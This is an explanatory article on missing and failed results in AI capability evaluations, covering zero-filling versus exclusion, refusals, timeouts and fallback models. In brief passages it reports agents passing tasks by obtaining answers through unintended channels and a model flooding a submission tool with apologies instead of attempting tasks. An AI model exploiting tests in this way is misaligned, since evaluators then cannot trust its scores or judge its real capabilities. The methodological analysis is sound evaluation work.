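# Failed elicitations and missing results in evaluations of AI capabilities

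## How evaluation results go missing, and what a zero then claims

A capability evaluation measures what an AI model can do. An evaluator gives the model a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them, and reports the percentage it solved. Companies use these percentages to compare models, and governments use them to judge, for instance, how much a model could help someone plan a cyberattack.

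Some attempts produce nothing a grader can mark, because the server rejects the request, the answer breaks off partway, the model refuses, or the machine it was working on crashes. The evaluator still has to record a result, and often records a zero. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, counts refusals, unreadable answers, software errors and items with no recoverable output as incorrect. This prevents a model from raising its score by skipping hard questions. But the final percentage doesn't distinguish wrong answers from missing ones, so a reader who takes it as a measure of ability will conclude that the model can't answer questions on which its ability was never measured.

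A *run* is one attempt by one model at one task under one *setting*, which is a combination of prompt, tools, limits and *scaffold*. The scaffold is the software around a model that feeds it prompts, gives it tools and carries out its actions. *Elicitation* means getting a model to show what it can do, through better prompts, tools or scaffolds, more computation or further training. A run is a *failed elicitation* when its outcome reflects how the evaluator asked, equipped or connected the model rather than whether the model has the ability. A *missing result* is a run, a setting or a whole benchmark with no valid score. *Zero-filling* records a missing result as a failure, while *exclusion* computes the score only over the runs with valid results.

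### From request to score

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can repair a broken program. The evaluator's software, called a scaffold, sends a request through an API to the provider, the company that hosts the model. The request contains the task description, a list of tools, and parameters such as the maximum length of an answer. The provider runs the model and sends text back. If the text contains a tool call, a command in a format the scaffold recognises, the scaffold executes it inside a container, an isolated and disposable computing environment, and returns the output to the model. This loop may repeat hundreds of times. When the model stops, or its time or token budget runs out, a grader checks the model's work and scores it.

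A request can fail before the model processes any of it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks and collects results from others, measured how this affects scores by running the same model through different providers. It used GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and averaged four runs. It retried each question up to three times after an error and counted any remaining error as a wrong answer. Several providers returned rate-limit errors, meaning they rejected requests above some permitted number, and their scores suffered substantially. Epoch AI defends counting errors as wrong answers in a test of providers, but on its public results page it clears the errors before reporting a score, except in pathological cases.

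Answers can also come back empty, cut short or unreadable. Epoch AI saw empty responses, responses that broke off before the length limit, and providers whose actual limit was lower than advertised. Occasionally a model repeated part of its answer until it reached the limit. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, the failed records of one model, Ministral Reasoning, contained token identifiers (the numbers that stand for pieces of text inside a model) but no readable answer. Claude Fable 5 returned no text on six questions, with three attempts at each. The records do not fully explain either failure.

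One fault on Epoch AI's list is worse than these because it is hard to notice. For the open model GPT-OSS, Amazon's hosting service did not receive the parameter that controls how much the model reasons before answering. Runs set to low, medium and high effort all returned scores, but performance was the same at all three levels. An evaluator who did not compare the scores would have reported results for three settings after testing only one.

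Refusals are another cause of missing results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reviewed 6,390 transcripts of nine models attempting 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times each. About 30% of the transcripts of one model, which the Institute calls B4, were some 800 messages long, and 95% of B4's messages in these were variants of an apology for not complying. B4 typically entered the apology through the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times over 710 attempts, so the checking tool received a long series of wrong answers. The Institute concluded that it could not comment on whether B4 could solve the tasks it had not attempted. Other models wrote after a while that the task was impossible, or asked the user for help, and made no further tool calls.

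A pass rate shows none of this, and the scoring software may hide it. In *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), a study of how the date in a model's instructions affects its test results, some dates led small Llama models to refuse. The scoring counted the refusals as wrong answers, even on 11 of the 18 affected items from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, where the response contained no answer letter to extract. Refusals can also be mislabelled as formatting problems. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests models as graders of other models' output, points out that this happens when software logs a refusal as an unparseable answer.

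Evaluations can also fail at tool calls. *MANTRA* (2026), a benchmark of whether tool-using agents comply with procedures, reports that GPT-OSS left no parseable record in 7.6% of its attempts. Claude Haiku 4.5 crashed in fewer than 0.5%, but in the cabin-safety domain 21% of its failures were runs in which it wrote prose and never called a tool. The UK AI Security Institute found three models that included a tool call in less than 75% of their messages. Each time a model left one out, the scaffold prompted it to continue, and those prompts used up the token budget and cluttered the model's context. The Institute thought that rewording the prompts might raise the rate, in which case at least some of these failures would be easy to fix.

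Long tasks can also fail because the agent runs out of time or the system running it crashes. *KISS* (2026), a test of agents that set up Earth-science simulations, stops every process at 60 minutes, and some of its failed trials ended there while the agent was still working. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes the system on which the Chinese company DeepSeek runs its agents. It reports that one agent searched through every file from the root directory down, an ordinary if careless command that triggered a bug and crashed the operating system's kernel.

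The fullest count of such losses comes from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks for agents. In the failure analysis in *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) excluded roughly 27% of the runs because of infrastructure failures: runner failures, authentication errors, provider interruptions, container crashes and timeouts during setup. On the repaired benchmark, more than half of the failed runs ended because the agent ran out of time. The share was 18% with Google's Gemini CLI as the scaffold and about 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code. A run that times out can still pass, because the grader examines the state in which the agent left the container. Of the timed-out runs that were graded, 11.8% passed.

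The last source of misleading zeros is the grader itself. The same audit found that 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 needed repair, most commonly because the instructions and the check didn't match. On one task, which requires a program that works in both C and Python, the average pass rate across agents rose from 5% to 80% after the tests were repaired. On another, which involves segmenting images of cells, it rose from 0% to 53.3%, so a zero before the repair gave no information about any agent. Buchanan and colleagues conclude that on five tasks of this kind, agents had often produced valid solutions that the old checks rejected.

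Some of these failures are hard to attribute to either the model or the infrastructure. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, tries to separate the two by leaving infrastructure failures unscored and counting invalid tool calls, protocol violations and budgets that the agent itself exhausted as failures. *KISS* treats its timeouts as infrastructure failures. Both choices are defensible, since the exit code is the same whether an agent ran out of time because it took unnecessary steps, because the provider was slow, or because somebody set the limit too low.

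### Missing runs, missing settings, missing benchmarks

The smallest gaps are single runs that fail in a setting that otherwise worked. In the original run of *The LALA Benchmark*, 41 of 4,012 responses (1.0%) were blank, and in a larger run with reworded questions, 860 of 36,227 (2.4%) failed. The benchmark scored all of these as zero. Of the 860 failures, 757 came from Ministral Reasoning, which failed on every version of 23 questions. A low overall rate of missing results can thus look harmless even when nearly all of the zeros fall on one model. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, OpenAI left problems out instead of scoring them as zero. According to Epoch AI, it ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems because of infrastructure trouble.

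A whole setting goes missing from the results when too few of its runs return answers to support a score. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, ran into this in April 2025, and its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) treats missing answers in two ways. At medium reasoning effort, OpenAI's o3 returned answers to 93 of the 100 tasks in the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1, and ARC Prize marked the other seven as incorrect and reported a score of 53%. At high effort, o3 returned 37 of 100, and the table lists "N/A" instead of a score. ARC Prize explained in a later post that its testing software made only synchronous calls, which keep the connection open until the full answer arrives, and that it consistently ran into timeouts at higher reasoning limits. Some providers had begun to offer a "background mode" to handle such failures. Some of o3's missing answers at high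 effort may therefore have been due to the connection rather than the model.

The largest gaps occur when the score for an entire benchmark is missing. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of training models when to refuse, reports that 112 files of refusal scores were missing for one harmfulness benchmark and 109 for each of two others. It shows averages that depend on these scores only where the required scores exist. A composite index needs every component, so one missing score leaves the whole index without a value.

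The ranking software beam handles small and large gaps in a method's results differently. Its documentation page *Missing data in benchmark scores* explains that if a method ran on eight of ten datasets, beam summarises those eight. If a method has no result on some metric, beam by default stops with an error and requires the user to choose a policy. The page also explains what each filler value assumes. Filling in a zero treats a crash as the worst possible result, using the column average pulls the method towards the middle of the field, and using the midpoint of the scale rewards the method for not running. None of these choices is wrong in itself, but each replaces a missing result with a number the method never produced.

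A run can also lack a valid result despite having a score, even a perfect one, if the model exploited the test, as happened in the testing of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* describes tasks that appeared to pass although the agent had obtained the answers through unintended channels, and notes that checking only the final output cannot reliably detect this. A grader can also give unearned credit without the model exploiting the test. *OmniStepBench* (2026) uses one language model to grade agents and a second to audit the first. The audit found 143 positive scores that the execution record did not support, including credit for runs that had timed out. The benchmark resets these scores to zero.

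Changing a score from one to zero is reasonable when the record shows that the agent never finished the task. It is less clearly right when the agent finished by looking up the answer, because such a run gives no evidence on whether the agent could have solved the task honestly. Scoring that run zero again treats a missing result as a failure.

### As-run performance and reachable capability

Whether any of these zeros is a mistake depends on what the evaluator set out to measure. Two quantities compete for the same percentage.

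*As-run performance* is how often the whole system, with its errors and refusals, delivers a correct result under the stated setting. *Reachable capability* is how well the model could do with a stated, moderate amount of further elicitation. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, makes nearly the same distinction, separating typical real-world performance from the upper bound of a model's capability. This guidance, which comes from public institutes in nine countries and the European Union, notes that a prompt that works badly with a given model reveals little about what that model could do with an appropriate one.

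A company choosing an assistant for its customers wants to know how the model performs in use. If the assistant refuses one request in ten, those customers go without an answer, so a zero for each refusal records what happened and no result is missing. A safety team deciding whether a model could help an attacker needs to know what the model is capable of, because an attacker will keep trying after the first malformed tool call. If that team scores a crashed run as zero, it is guessing that the model would have failed anyway.

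The results on time limits from Buchanan and colleagues show how far the two can come apart. At the standard limit GPT-5.4 scored about 20 percentage points higher in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold than in Terminus-2, a plain scaffold that the benchmark supplies for all models. When they extended the limit to as much as 32 times the original, most of the difference disappeared. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini a gap of 30 points shrank to 5. Someone who will enforce the standard limit in practice should care about the 20 points. Someone who wants to know which problems the model can solve should mostly ignore them. (Whether 32 times the original limit still counts as "moderate" is open to argument, which is why the definition asks the evaluator to state the amount.)

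Some zeros are wrong even as measures of as-run performance. If the check rejects a correct program, the system did deliver a correct result, so the score is wrong as a measure of either as-run performance or reachable capability. If the evaluator's own account ran out of quota, the error comes from a setup that no customer will use. A run that ends in a gradable wrong answer can also understate reachable capability, if a better prompt would have prevented the mistake. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, calls a failure "spurious" when it is easily fixed and does not reflect a real limit of the model. Such failures occur with or without an error message.

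### Three reasons for a gap

How much a missing result matters depends on why it is missing. Statisticians classify missing data by what the missingness depends on, a scheme that goes back to Donald Rubin.

Data are *missing completely at random* when the reason they are missing has nothing to do with the outcome. Suppose one agent crashes a shared machine and ends another agent's run. The crash didn't depend on whether the second agent was about to succeed, so runs lost this way are, on average, like the ones that survived. Leaving them out makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

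Data are *missing at random*, a confusing name, when the chance that a result is missing depends on facts the evaluator has observed but, among runs that share those facts, not on the result itself. The crashes in *MANTRA* may fit this definition. GPT-OSS crashed in 7.6% of attempts overall and in 23.4% of those in the operations domain, so operations tasks are underrepresented among its completed runs. Because the evaluator knows each run's domain, they can correct for this, for example by computing a success rate within each domain and weighting the domains by their planned size. The correction works only if, within operations, crashes were equally likely on easy and hard tasks.

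Data are *missing not at random* when whether a result is missing depends on what the result would have been, even after accounting for everything observed. The high-effort runs of o3 seem to fit this description. ARC Prize noticed that the answers that came back first were more accurate than those that came back later, and that the tasks that never came back tended to be ones that models at lower effort also failed. A plausible explanation is that hard puzzles lead to long reasoning, which runs into the timeout, so runs that were likely to fail were also more likely to go missing. The lower-effort results can partly correct for this because they are an observed measure of difficulty. The more fully they capture difficulty, the closer the data are to being *missing at random*.

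Individual failures can be hard to classify under this scheme. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) simulates all three patterns to test a statistical method. It classifies safety refusals, along with slow connections and rate limits, as missing completely at random because it treats such failures as external. A page later, it gives items that trigger a model's safety mechanisms as an example of data missing not at random. The first classification is hard to accept. In *JudgeSense*, one model declined a quarter of the relevance items while another declined none on identical prompts, and rewording a prompt could change whether a model answered at all. Refusals there depended on the model, the item and the wording, so they were not purely random. They may still have little to do with ability if they depend on the subject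 matter, which the evaluator can see. Determining whether refusals fall on items the model would have got wrong requires evidence about those particular refusals, which the error label does not provide.

### The size of the error

The consequences of zero-filling and exclusion follow from a short calculation. Suppose the evaluator plans $N$ runs, one for each task, and a share $m$ of them go missing. Among the valid runs the success rate is $p$. Let $q$ be the *would-be success rate*: the share of the missing runs that would have succeeded had the failure not occurred. The valid runs contribute $(1-m)pN$ successes and the missing ones would have contributed $mqN$, so the rate over the full set of tasks is

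$$R = (1-m)p + mq.$$

Zero-filling reports $(1-m)p$. It falls short of $R$ by $mq$, so its error is $-mq$. Exclusion reports $p$, and its error is

$$p - R = p - (1-m)p - mq = m(p-q).$$

Counting missing runs as zeros can never overstate the success rate across all runs, provided that the recorded successes are genuine. Excluding missing runs can overstate the rate if they were less likely to succeed than the valid ones, or understate it if they were more likely to.

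Zero-filling produces an error of $mq$, and dropping the missing runs produces an error of $m|p-q|$. When $p$ is above zero, zero-filling gives the larger error exactly when $q > p/2$, meaning that the missing runs would have succeeded more than half as often as the valid ones did. If $q$ is greater than $p$, this condition always holds, and zero-filling is worse because $q$ exceeds $q-p$. If $q$ is at most $p$, zero-filling is worse when $q > p-q$, which simplifies to $q > p/2$. The share $m$ scales both errors equally, so it doesn't affect which is larger.

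Suppose a model is run once on each of 100 tasks, 20 runs fail for technical reasons, and the model solves 48 of the other 80 tasks. The missing share is then $m = 0.2$, and the success rate on completed runs is $p = 0.6$. Counting the failed runs as zeros gives a score of 48%, while excluding them gives 60%. If all 100 runs had worked, the score would have been between 48%, if the model solved none of the 20 missing tasks, and 68%, if it solved all of them.

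| Would-be success rate $q$ | Successes lost among the 20 failed runs | Full rate | Error of zero-filling (48%) | Error of exclusion (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 48% | 0 | +12 points |
| 0.15 | 3 | 51% | −3 points | +9 points |
| 0.3 | 6 | 54% | −6 points | +6 points |
| 0.6 | 12 | 60% | −12 points | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 68% | −20 points | −8 points |

At $q = 0.3$, half of $p$, the full rate is 54% and both methods are off by six points. Results that are missing completely at random correspond, on average, to the row with $q = 0.6$, where exclusion gives exactly the full rate and zero-filling understates it by twelve points. The zeros are correct only in the top row.

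Exploited tests would lower the bottom of this range. If five of the 48 successes came from agents that had found the answer key, there would be 43 valid successes and 25 missing results, so the full rate could be anywhere from 43% to 68%.

The full rate is what the model would have scored under the same setting without the failures. If the failures count as part of the system under test, its as-run performance is 48%, and $q$ is not needed. The full rate is a first step toward estimating reachable capability, since further elicitation might also turn some of the 32 gradable wrong answers into right ones.

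The possible range is always $m$ wide, so when $m$ is small, it matters little how the missing runs are treated. In the additional experiments of *From Evidence to Action*, 11 of 2,073 planned runs stayed unscored, and their treatment can change the overall success rate by at most about half a percentage point. If a benchmark lost 27% of its runs, the share that Buchanan and colleagues filtered out, the treatment of the missing runs could matter more than most differences between leading models.

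The high-effort runs of o3 are an extreme case, with only 37 of 100 tasks returned, at 82% accuracy ($m = 0.63$, $p = 0.82$). Zero-filling would give about 30% and exclusion 82%, while the true score could be anywhere from 30% to 93%. ARC Prize called its partial figures at best an upper bound on performance. That is true only if the missing tasks were no easier than the returned ones, for which ARC Prize did have evidence. Zero-filling and exclusion are equally far off when accuracy on the missing tasks, $q$, is 0.41. If high effort had merely matched the 53% that o3 scored at medium effort, $q$ would have been about 0.36, and zero-filling would have been closer than exclusion, though still 23 points too low. If the high-effort score had been above about 56%, exclusion would have been closer.

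## The view that a failed run should count as a failure

Scoring every failed run as zero is the simplest rule, and for as-run performance it is also the right one. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the rulebook of a company that ranks models in an Intelligence Index, covers a benchmark of legal work in which an agent reads case documents and drafts memos and contract changes. A run that the agent abandons, that reaches the limit on turns or that ends in an empty file earns zero on every measure of quality. A law firm that wanted the memo would have no memo. The evaluator has observed that outcome, so the zero fills no gap. (Epoch AI counts API errors as wrong answers in its test of providers for much the same reason.)

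Some zeros of this kind reflect a lasting limit of the model. HLE-Diamond is a set of 1,000 very hard exam questions, 272 of which include an image. Models that cannot accept images receive only the text, but Artificial Analysis still grades them on all 1,000 questions. These models can't be used to read diagrams, and leaving out the image questions would hide that.

A rule fixed in advance also leaves the evaluator less to decide after seeing the results. On GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long documents, Artificial Analysis attempts 100 tasks five times each and always divides by 500, counting errors and missing attempts as zeros. If a model succeeds in 250 attempts and 25 others crash, it scores 50%. If the evaluator could exclude the crashes afterwards, the score would rise to 52.6% (250 out of 475). The top six entries in version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index, as Artificial Analysis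 announced them, scored 53, 53, 51, 50, 48 and 47, so excluding a few crashes could change their order. The evaluator still has some discretion. Artificial Analysis retries a failed request up to 30 times, reviews by hand whatever still fails, and has to judge when persistent API failures have spoiled a result and it should be withheld.

Scoring failed runs as zero also keeps the tasks the same for every model. Evaluators can get the same effect by dropping a question for all models whenever one of them fails on it, but then a few failures can remove many questions. In the original run of *The LALA Benchmark*, 41 responses were blank, about 1% of the total, and they fell on 39 of the 236 questions. Dropping those 39 questions would have removed a sixth of the benchmark, even though 16 of the 17 models had answered most of them.

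Leaving declined tasks out of the score also gives models an incentive to decline hard ones. Suppose a model would solve 60 of 100 tasks, but declines the 30 hardest, of which it would have solved five. Its score rises from 60% to 79% (55 of 70) if the evaluator leaves out the declined tasks, but falls to 55% if they count as failures. Several of the agent tests that Artificial Analysis runs do let models abandon a task, using a tool that comes with an instruction not to use it to escape difficulty. The company wants models to decline in one test, AA-Omniscience, which measures knowledge. Its net score subtracts points for wrong answers and treats abstentions as neutral, so a model that doesn't know an answer does better to abstain than to guess.

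Counting a run as a failure doesn't always mean scoring it zero. The legal benchmark also reports hallucinations per task, meaning claims that contradict the case documents or have no basis in them. An agent that submitted nothing would get a perfect score on that measure, so Artificial Analysis leaves failed runs out of it.

### The comparison with clinical trials

Medicine has a similar rule, called *intention to treat*. In a randomised trial, researchers analyse every patient as part of the group they were randomly assigned to, even if the patient stopped taking the drug after a week. Suppose a drug has side effects that drive the sickest patients to give it up. Comparing only those who finished the course would make the drug look better than it is, because the comparison would leave out the hardest cases. Including everyone shows what happens when doctors prescribe the drug and some patients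 don't take it.

The comparison holds well for as-run performance, which includes dropped requests. Counting every planned run also guards against the same bias, because losing the runs on a model's hardest tasks no longer raises its average.

The analogy with intention to treat breaks down when a measurement is missing. Researchers can still measure the blood pressure of a patient who has stopped taking a blood-pressure drug, and they use that reading. Intention to treat determines which group the patient belongs to, but it doesn't supply a reading for a patient who has moved away and can't be found. For that, the researchers need a further assumption. Trials of methods to stop smoking commonly count people they cannot reach as still smoking, which is much closer to scoring a failed run as zero. For an evaluator interested in as-run performance, the lack of an answer is itself the result,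 but an evaluator interested in reachable capability is missing the measurement, as researchers are when they can't find a patient.

The medical rule also has a narrower purpose, which is to protect the balance between groups that random assignment creates. In a benchmark every model attempts every task, so there is no such balance to protect. Dropping a question for all models keeps the comparison even, but it has the drawback illustrated by LALA's blanks.

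The two rules can also err in different directions. Patients who don't take their assigned drug usually make the two groups more alike, so intention to treat tends to understate a drug's effect. That error is cautious in a trial meant to show that a drug works, but it makes success easier in a trial meant to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one. In the second kind of trial, statisticians therefore also want an analysis of the patients who followed the protocol. Tests for dangerous capabilities resemble that kind of trial, because a low score is reassuring and scoring a crash as zero makes the model look safer. In a ranking, zeros needn't make models look more alike, since one model may get most of them.

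### The same rule in two runs of LALA

*The LALA Benchmark* asks models open-ended questions, and judges mark each answer 0, 1 or 2. The scores below are percentages of the maximum. In the original run, which used human judges, only 1.0% of the responses were blank. The average score over all models would have risen by one point if every blank had earned full marks, and by about 0.4 points if the blanks had scored as well as the other answers.

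The blanks were unevenly spread. Ministral 3 14B Base, which lacks the later training that teaches models to answer questions, left 22 of its 236 responses blank, or 9.3%. But it scored only 2.5% on the main question set, so if the missing answers would have been right as often as its others, the blanks lowered its score by about a quarter of a point. When the evaluators recalculated the scores using only questions that every model had answered, no score changed by more than 1.3 points and the top eight models kept their ranks.

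In the run with reworded questions, each model received 2,131 prompts and GPT-5.6 Sol was the main judge. Ministral Reasoning gave no readable answer to 757 of them (35.5%). It scored 19.3% with these failures counted as zeros and 29.8% over its 1,374 readable answers. Multiplying 29.8% by the share of prompts with readable answers gives 19.2%, almost exactly the published 19.3%, so the zeros account for the whole difference between the two scores.

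| | Original run, all 17 models | Reworded run, Ministral Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Blank or failed responses | 41 of 4,012 | 757 of 2,131 |
| Missing share | 1.0% | 35.5% |
| Score with zeros | 39.7% | 19.3% |
| Points lost if the missing answers would have matched the rest | about 0.4 | about 10.5 |
| Points lost if they would all have earned full marks | about 1 | about 35 |

(The 39.7% covers the 222 questions that both runs share.)

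In the reworded run, which of two sibling models comes out ahead also depends on the rule. With failures counted as zeros, Ministral Reasoning trails Ministral Instruct by 19.3% to 27.9%. On the 199 questions for which Reasoning produced at least one readable answer, it leads by 29.8% to 28.3%. In the original run, where Reasoning had no blanks, the human judges also placed it behind, at 29.7% against 34.9%. The judges and the answers differed between the runs, so this doesn't settle which model is better, but it does make the 1.5-point lead look like weak evidence for Reasoning.

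In the original run, Ministral Reasoning returned text for all 236 questions at a temperature of 1 (temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word). The reworded run used a temperature of 0, which may have caused the failures, although the prompts had changed too. For somebody who plans to run the model exactly as in the reworded run, 19.3% is a fair forecast. As a measure of the model's knowledge of language, it is about a third too low if the failed answers would have been as good as the readable ones.

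Claude Fable 5, the top scorer, failed 47 times in the reworded run for a different reason. The logs record content filtering in every case. In the original run, it left six questions blank, including one about a passage of Kant where the question's author had inserted the word "genome". The word may have triggered a biology filter, but the records don't confirm it.

### Scores "with fallback"

Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but has additional safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains how these safeguards affect a test. Classifiers, small programs that sort text, screen each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. In the API, a flagged prompt produces a refusal instead of an answer. The evaluator can score that as a failure or turn on a fallback, which retries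 the prompt on the older Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's coding tool, the fallback is automatic and appears only as a separate event in the log, so an evaluator who reads only the answers won't notice it.

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 with the fallback on and scored whichever answer came back. Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions, and the combined score of 64.9 put Fable 5 first in the index. A request that the safeguards block can therefore still receive full credit for a different model's answer. Without a fallback, the company's general rules apply. Questions that every available API blocks "may lower scores", so they in effect count as wrong answers, though the company considers the effect immaterial. Artificial Analysis now lists Claude Opus 5.5 "with fallback" too, presumably in the same sense.

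*Claude Opus 5.5* reports that when safeguards intervened in Anthropic's own tests of that model, another model completed the task. Opus 4.8 did so in cybersecurity, and Opus 5 in biology and the development of advanced language models. Anthropic thinks this probably lowered the scores. The same page includes a test of office automation that the software company Zapier ran without a fallback, counting every intervention as a failure. According to Anthropic, this gives a lower score than users would see in practice.

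What these scores measure becomes clearer in symbols. Let $f$ be the share of tasks on which the fallback steps in, $a$ the success rate of the named model on the remaining tasks, and $b$ the success rate on the tasks with fallback. The score with fallback is

$$(1-f)a + fb,$$

while counting each intervention as a failure gives $(1-f)a$. The two differ by $fb$, which is the substitute's contribution.

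Vals AI, another company that tests models, publishes enough to work this out. It turned the fallback on because it had seen many refusals on biology and cybersecurity questions, according to its *Claude Fable 5* (2026). For the successor model, its *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports the same runs scored both ways. On SRE Bench, the fallback was used on 195 of 262 tasks. The score is 22.90% (60 successes) with the fallback and 10.69% (28 successes) if those tasks count as failures. So the runs with fallback succeeded on 32 of 195 tasks (16%), and Fable 5.1 on its own succeeded on 28 of 67 (42%). The same runs can therefore give a success rate of 11%, 23% or 42%, depending on how the fallback tasks are counted. The 42% figure covers only the quarter of tasks that the classifiers let through, which may be easier or harder than the others.

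Averaging over many benchmarks almost hides the effect of counting refusals as failures. Scoring Fable 5.1 this way lowers its overall Vals Index only from 67.87% to 66.85%. For Fable 5, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the index fell by about a fifth of a point, but the score on the science questions of GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and the model's rank on that benchmark fell from second to 94th.

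A score with fallback measures the as-run performance of a service made up of a classifier and two or more models. This is a sensible measure for a customer who will have the fallback switched on. The score can go out of date, because the provider can adjust the classifier at any time. After Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and released it again, Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reported a score of 54.8% on the coding benchmark APEX-SWE, roughly ten points below the model's June result. Mercor, which runs the benchmark, points to a new cybersecurity classifier that flags more harmless coding requests and sends them to Opus 4.8.

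### When readers take the score for ability

The main objection to scoring failed runs as zero is that people read a benchmark score as a measure of what the model can do. A reader who sees Fable 5 in 94th place on graduate-level science will think it is weak at science, when the low rank comes from refusals. The score with fallback misleads in the other direction, because it counts Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's. We can't tell from either score how Fable 5 would have done on the blocked questions.

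*Claude's Benchmark Problems* partly defends this view by arguing that evaluators should report how much of a model's capability developers can count on. A score taken with the safeguards bypassed would describe a version of the model that the public cannot use. This is a good reason to publish as-run performance, but it doesn't help a safety team that wants to know what the underlying model could do for someone who got past the filter.

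Defenders of scoring failed runs as zero can answer that it is enough to state that the score is as-run performance and to report the share of failed runs, because a reader can then work out the score with those runs excluded. *The LALA Benchmark* comes close to doing this. It lists each model's failures, gives their causes where the logs record them, and recalculates the affected scores.

When a score includes a fallback model's answers, readers also need the score without them. Artificial Analysis gives Fable 5 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, the larger exam from which HLE-Diamond comes, with Opus 4.8 answering 9% of the questions in its place. These figures show only that Fable 5 itself correctly answered between 44% and 53% of all the questions, or between 48% and 58% of those it was allowed to answer. Vals AI removes this uncertainty by publishing the scores with and without fallback and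 the number of tasks that used it.

A label helps only if people repeat it with the score. In its ranking for version 4.3, Artificial Analysis gives both "Claude Fable 5.1 (max with fallback)" and GPT-6 Astra a score of 53. If someone reports that tie without the words in brackets, readers won't know that it compares GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 and its substitute.

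## The view that failed runs should be rerun or left out

When a server rejects a request before the model has processed it, the error would be the same for a strong model as for a weak one. Evaluators who rerun or exclude such runs argue that the error shouldn't lower the score because it carries no information about the model's ability.

The argument can be put in terms of probability. Let $S$ mean that the model would have solved the task and $E$ that the run ended in an error. By Bayes' rule,

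$$P(S \mid E) = P(S)\,\frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E)}.$$

If an error is equally likely whether or not the model would have solved the task, it shouldn't change an evaluator's estimate of whether the model would have succeeded. An evaluator who gave the model a 70% chance of success before the error should still do so afterwards. Recording a zero treats that chance as 0%. The argument is weaker for timeouts, which are more likely on tasks the model finds hard and so give some evidence about whether it would have succeeded.

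A rerun is better than exclusion because it supplies the missing result, so exclusion is for runs that keep failing.

### Log, retry, leave out, publish

An evaluator who takes this view logs every error with its cause, separately from wrong answers, and repeats the affected runs up to a limit set beforehand. The evaluator then leaves any runs that still have no result out of the average and publishes how many there were for each model.

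Epoch AI follows a strict form of this approach on its Benchmarking Hub, where it resolves all errors before reporting a score, except in pathological cases. When the results are complete, there is no need to choose between scoring missing results as zero and excluding them.

Inspect, an evaluation framework that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed with Meridian Labs, has settings for several of these steps. According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, one errored sample (Inspect's term for a single problem) stops the whole evaluation by default. Evaluators can instead choose a number or share of errors to tolerate, such as five samples or 10%, or set Inspect never to stop. The page suggests that they might accept some errors during development but none in production. Stopping at the first error prevents a score from appearing with gaps that nobody has noticed.

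Inspect doesn't retry samples by default, as UK AISI's *inspect eval-retry* explains. If the evaluator turns retries on, a sample counts towards the error limit only after its retries run out. When someone runs a set of evaluations together, Inspect by default makes up to ten attempts to retry the ones that fail, according to UK AISI's *inspect eval-set*. Inspect also has a "working limit" that can prevent some timeouts. An ordinary time limit keeps running while a provider rejects requests, but the working limit excludes time spent waiting for a connection or retrying a rate-limited request, according to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*.

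*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tests 28 models on 142 questions about rules that Australian clinicians must follow, such as which vaccines the government funds for which groups. Each model answers every question twice, once unaided and once with the relevant rule supplied, for a total of 7,952 planned results. A model that says it doesn't know gets no credit, but a call that returns nothing because of a rate limit, connection fault or timeout is "never scored as a wrong answer".

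Thirty-eight results are missing, 28 of them because the evaluator gave every model an outdated rule on rheumatic fever. Three more were timeouts, one was a rate-limit error, and six were replies that the software couldn't read. Epstein regards the unreadable replies as real model behaviour and so didn't rerun them, but still left them out of the score. Leaving them out fits poorly with the argument for exclusion, since a model that sends an unreadable reply did receive the question. Claude Sonnet 5.5 twice sent two answers in one reply, the second correcting the first, but the setup may be partly to blame, since the model ran through a service that couldn't enforce the answer format.

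Epstein also reports how scores would change if these replies counted as wrong. Three of the six were to unaided questions, which determine the main score. Claude Fable 5 would drop 1.2 points to 81.0%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 would drop 0.6 points to 73.7%. The 95% confidence interval for Fable 5 runs from 74.9% to 87.8%, so the limited number of questions creates far more uncertainty than the treatment of these replies.

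Two more models got no score. The provider rejected all 284 calls to Gemma 4 31B. Qwen 3.8 27B returned 67 empty replies out of 284, or 24%, and Epstein decided that any score would rest on a biased subset of the questions. A drawback of requiring complete results is that Epstein's software gives no overall verdict for the benchmark while any result is missing, so Epstein had to apply the rule by hand.

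### When there is no wrong answer

On some tests, a zero stands for a particular answer rather than a failure. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) measures the cultural values of 20 models. Each question describes a situation and offers two legitimate courses of action. The score is the share of answers on one side, for instance the secular side rather than the sacred one. On that scale, entering a blank as zero would count it as an answer for the sacred side.

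Didenko and colleagues therefore exclude refusals and unreadable output. These made up 2,658 of 148,500 responses in the main English run (1.79%), and only 51 of them were explicit refusals. As a check, they filled the gaps with the most common answer to the same question and recalculated Kendall's W, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely the models' rankings agree across conditions. W changed by at most 0.0051.

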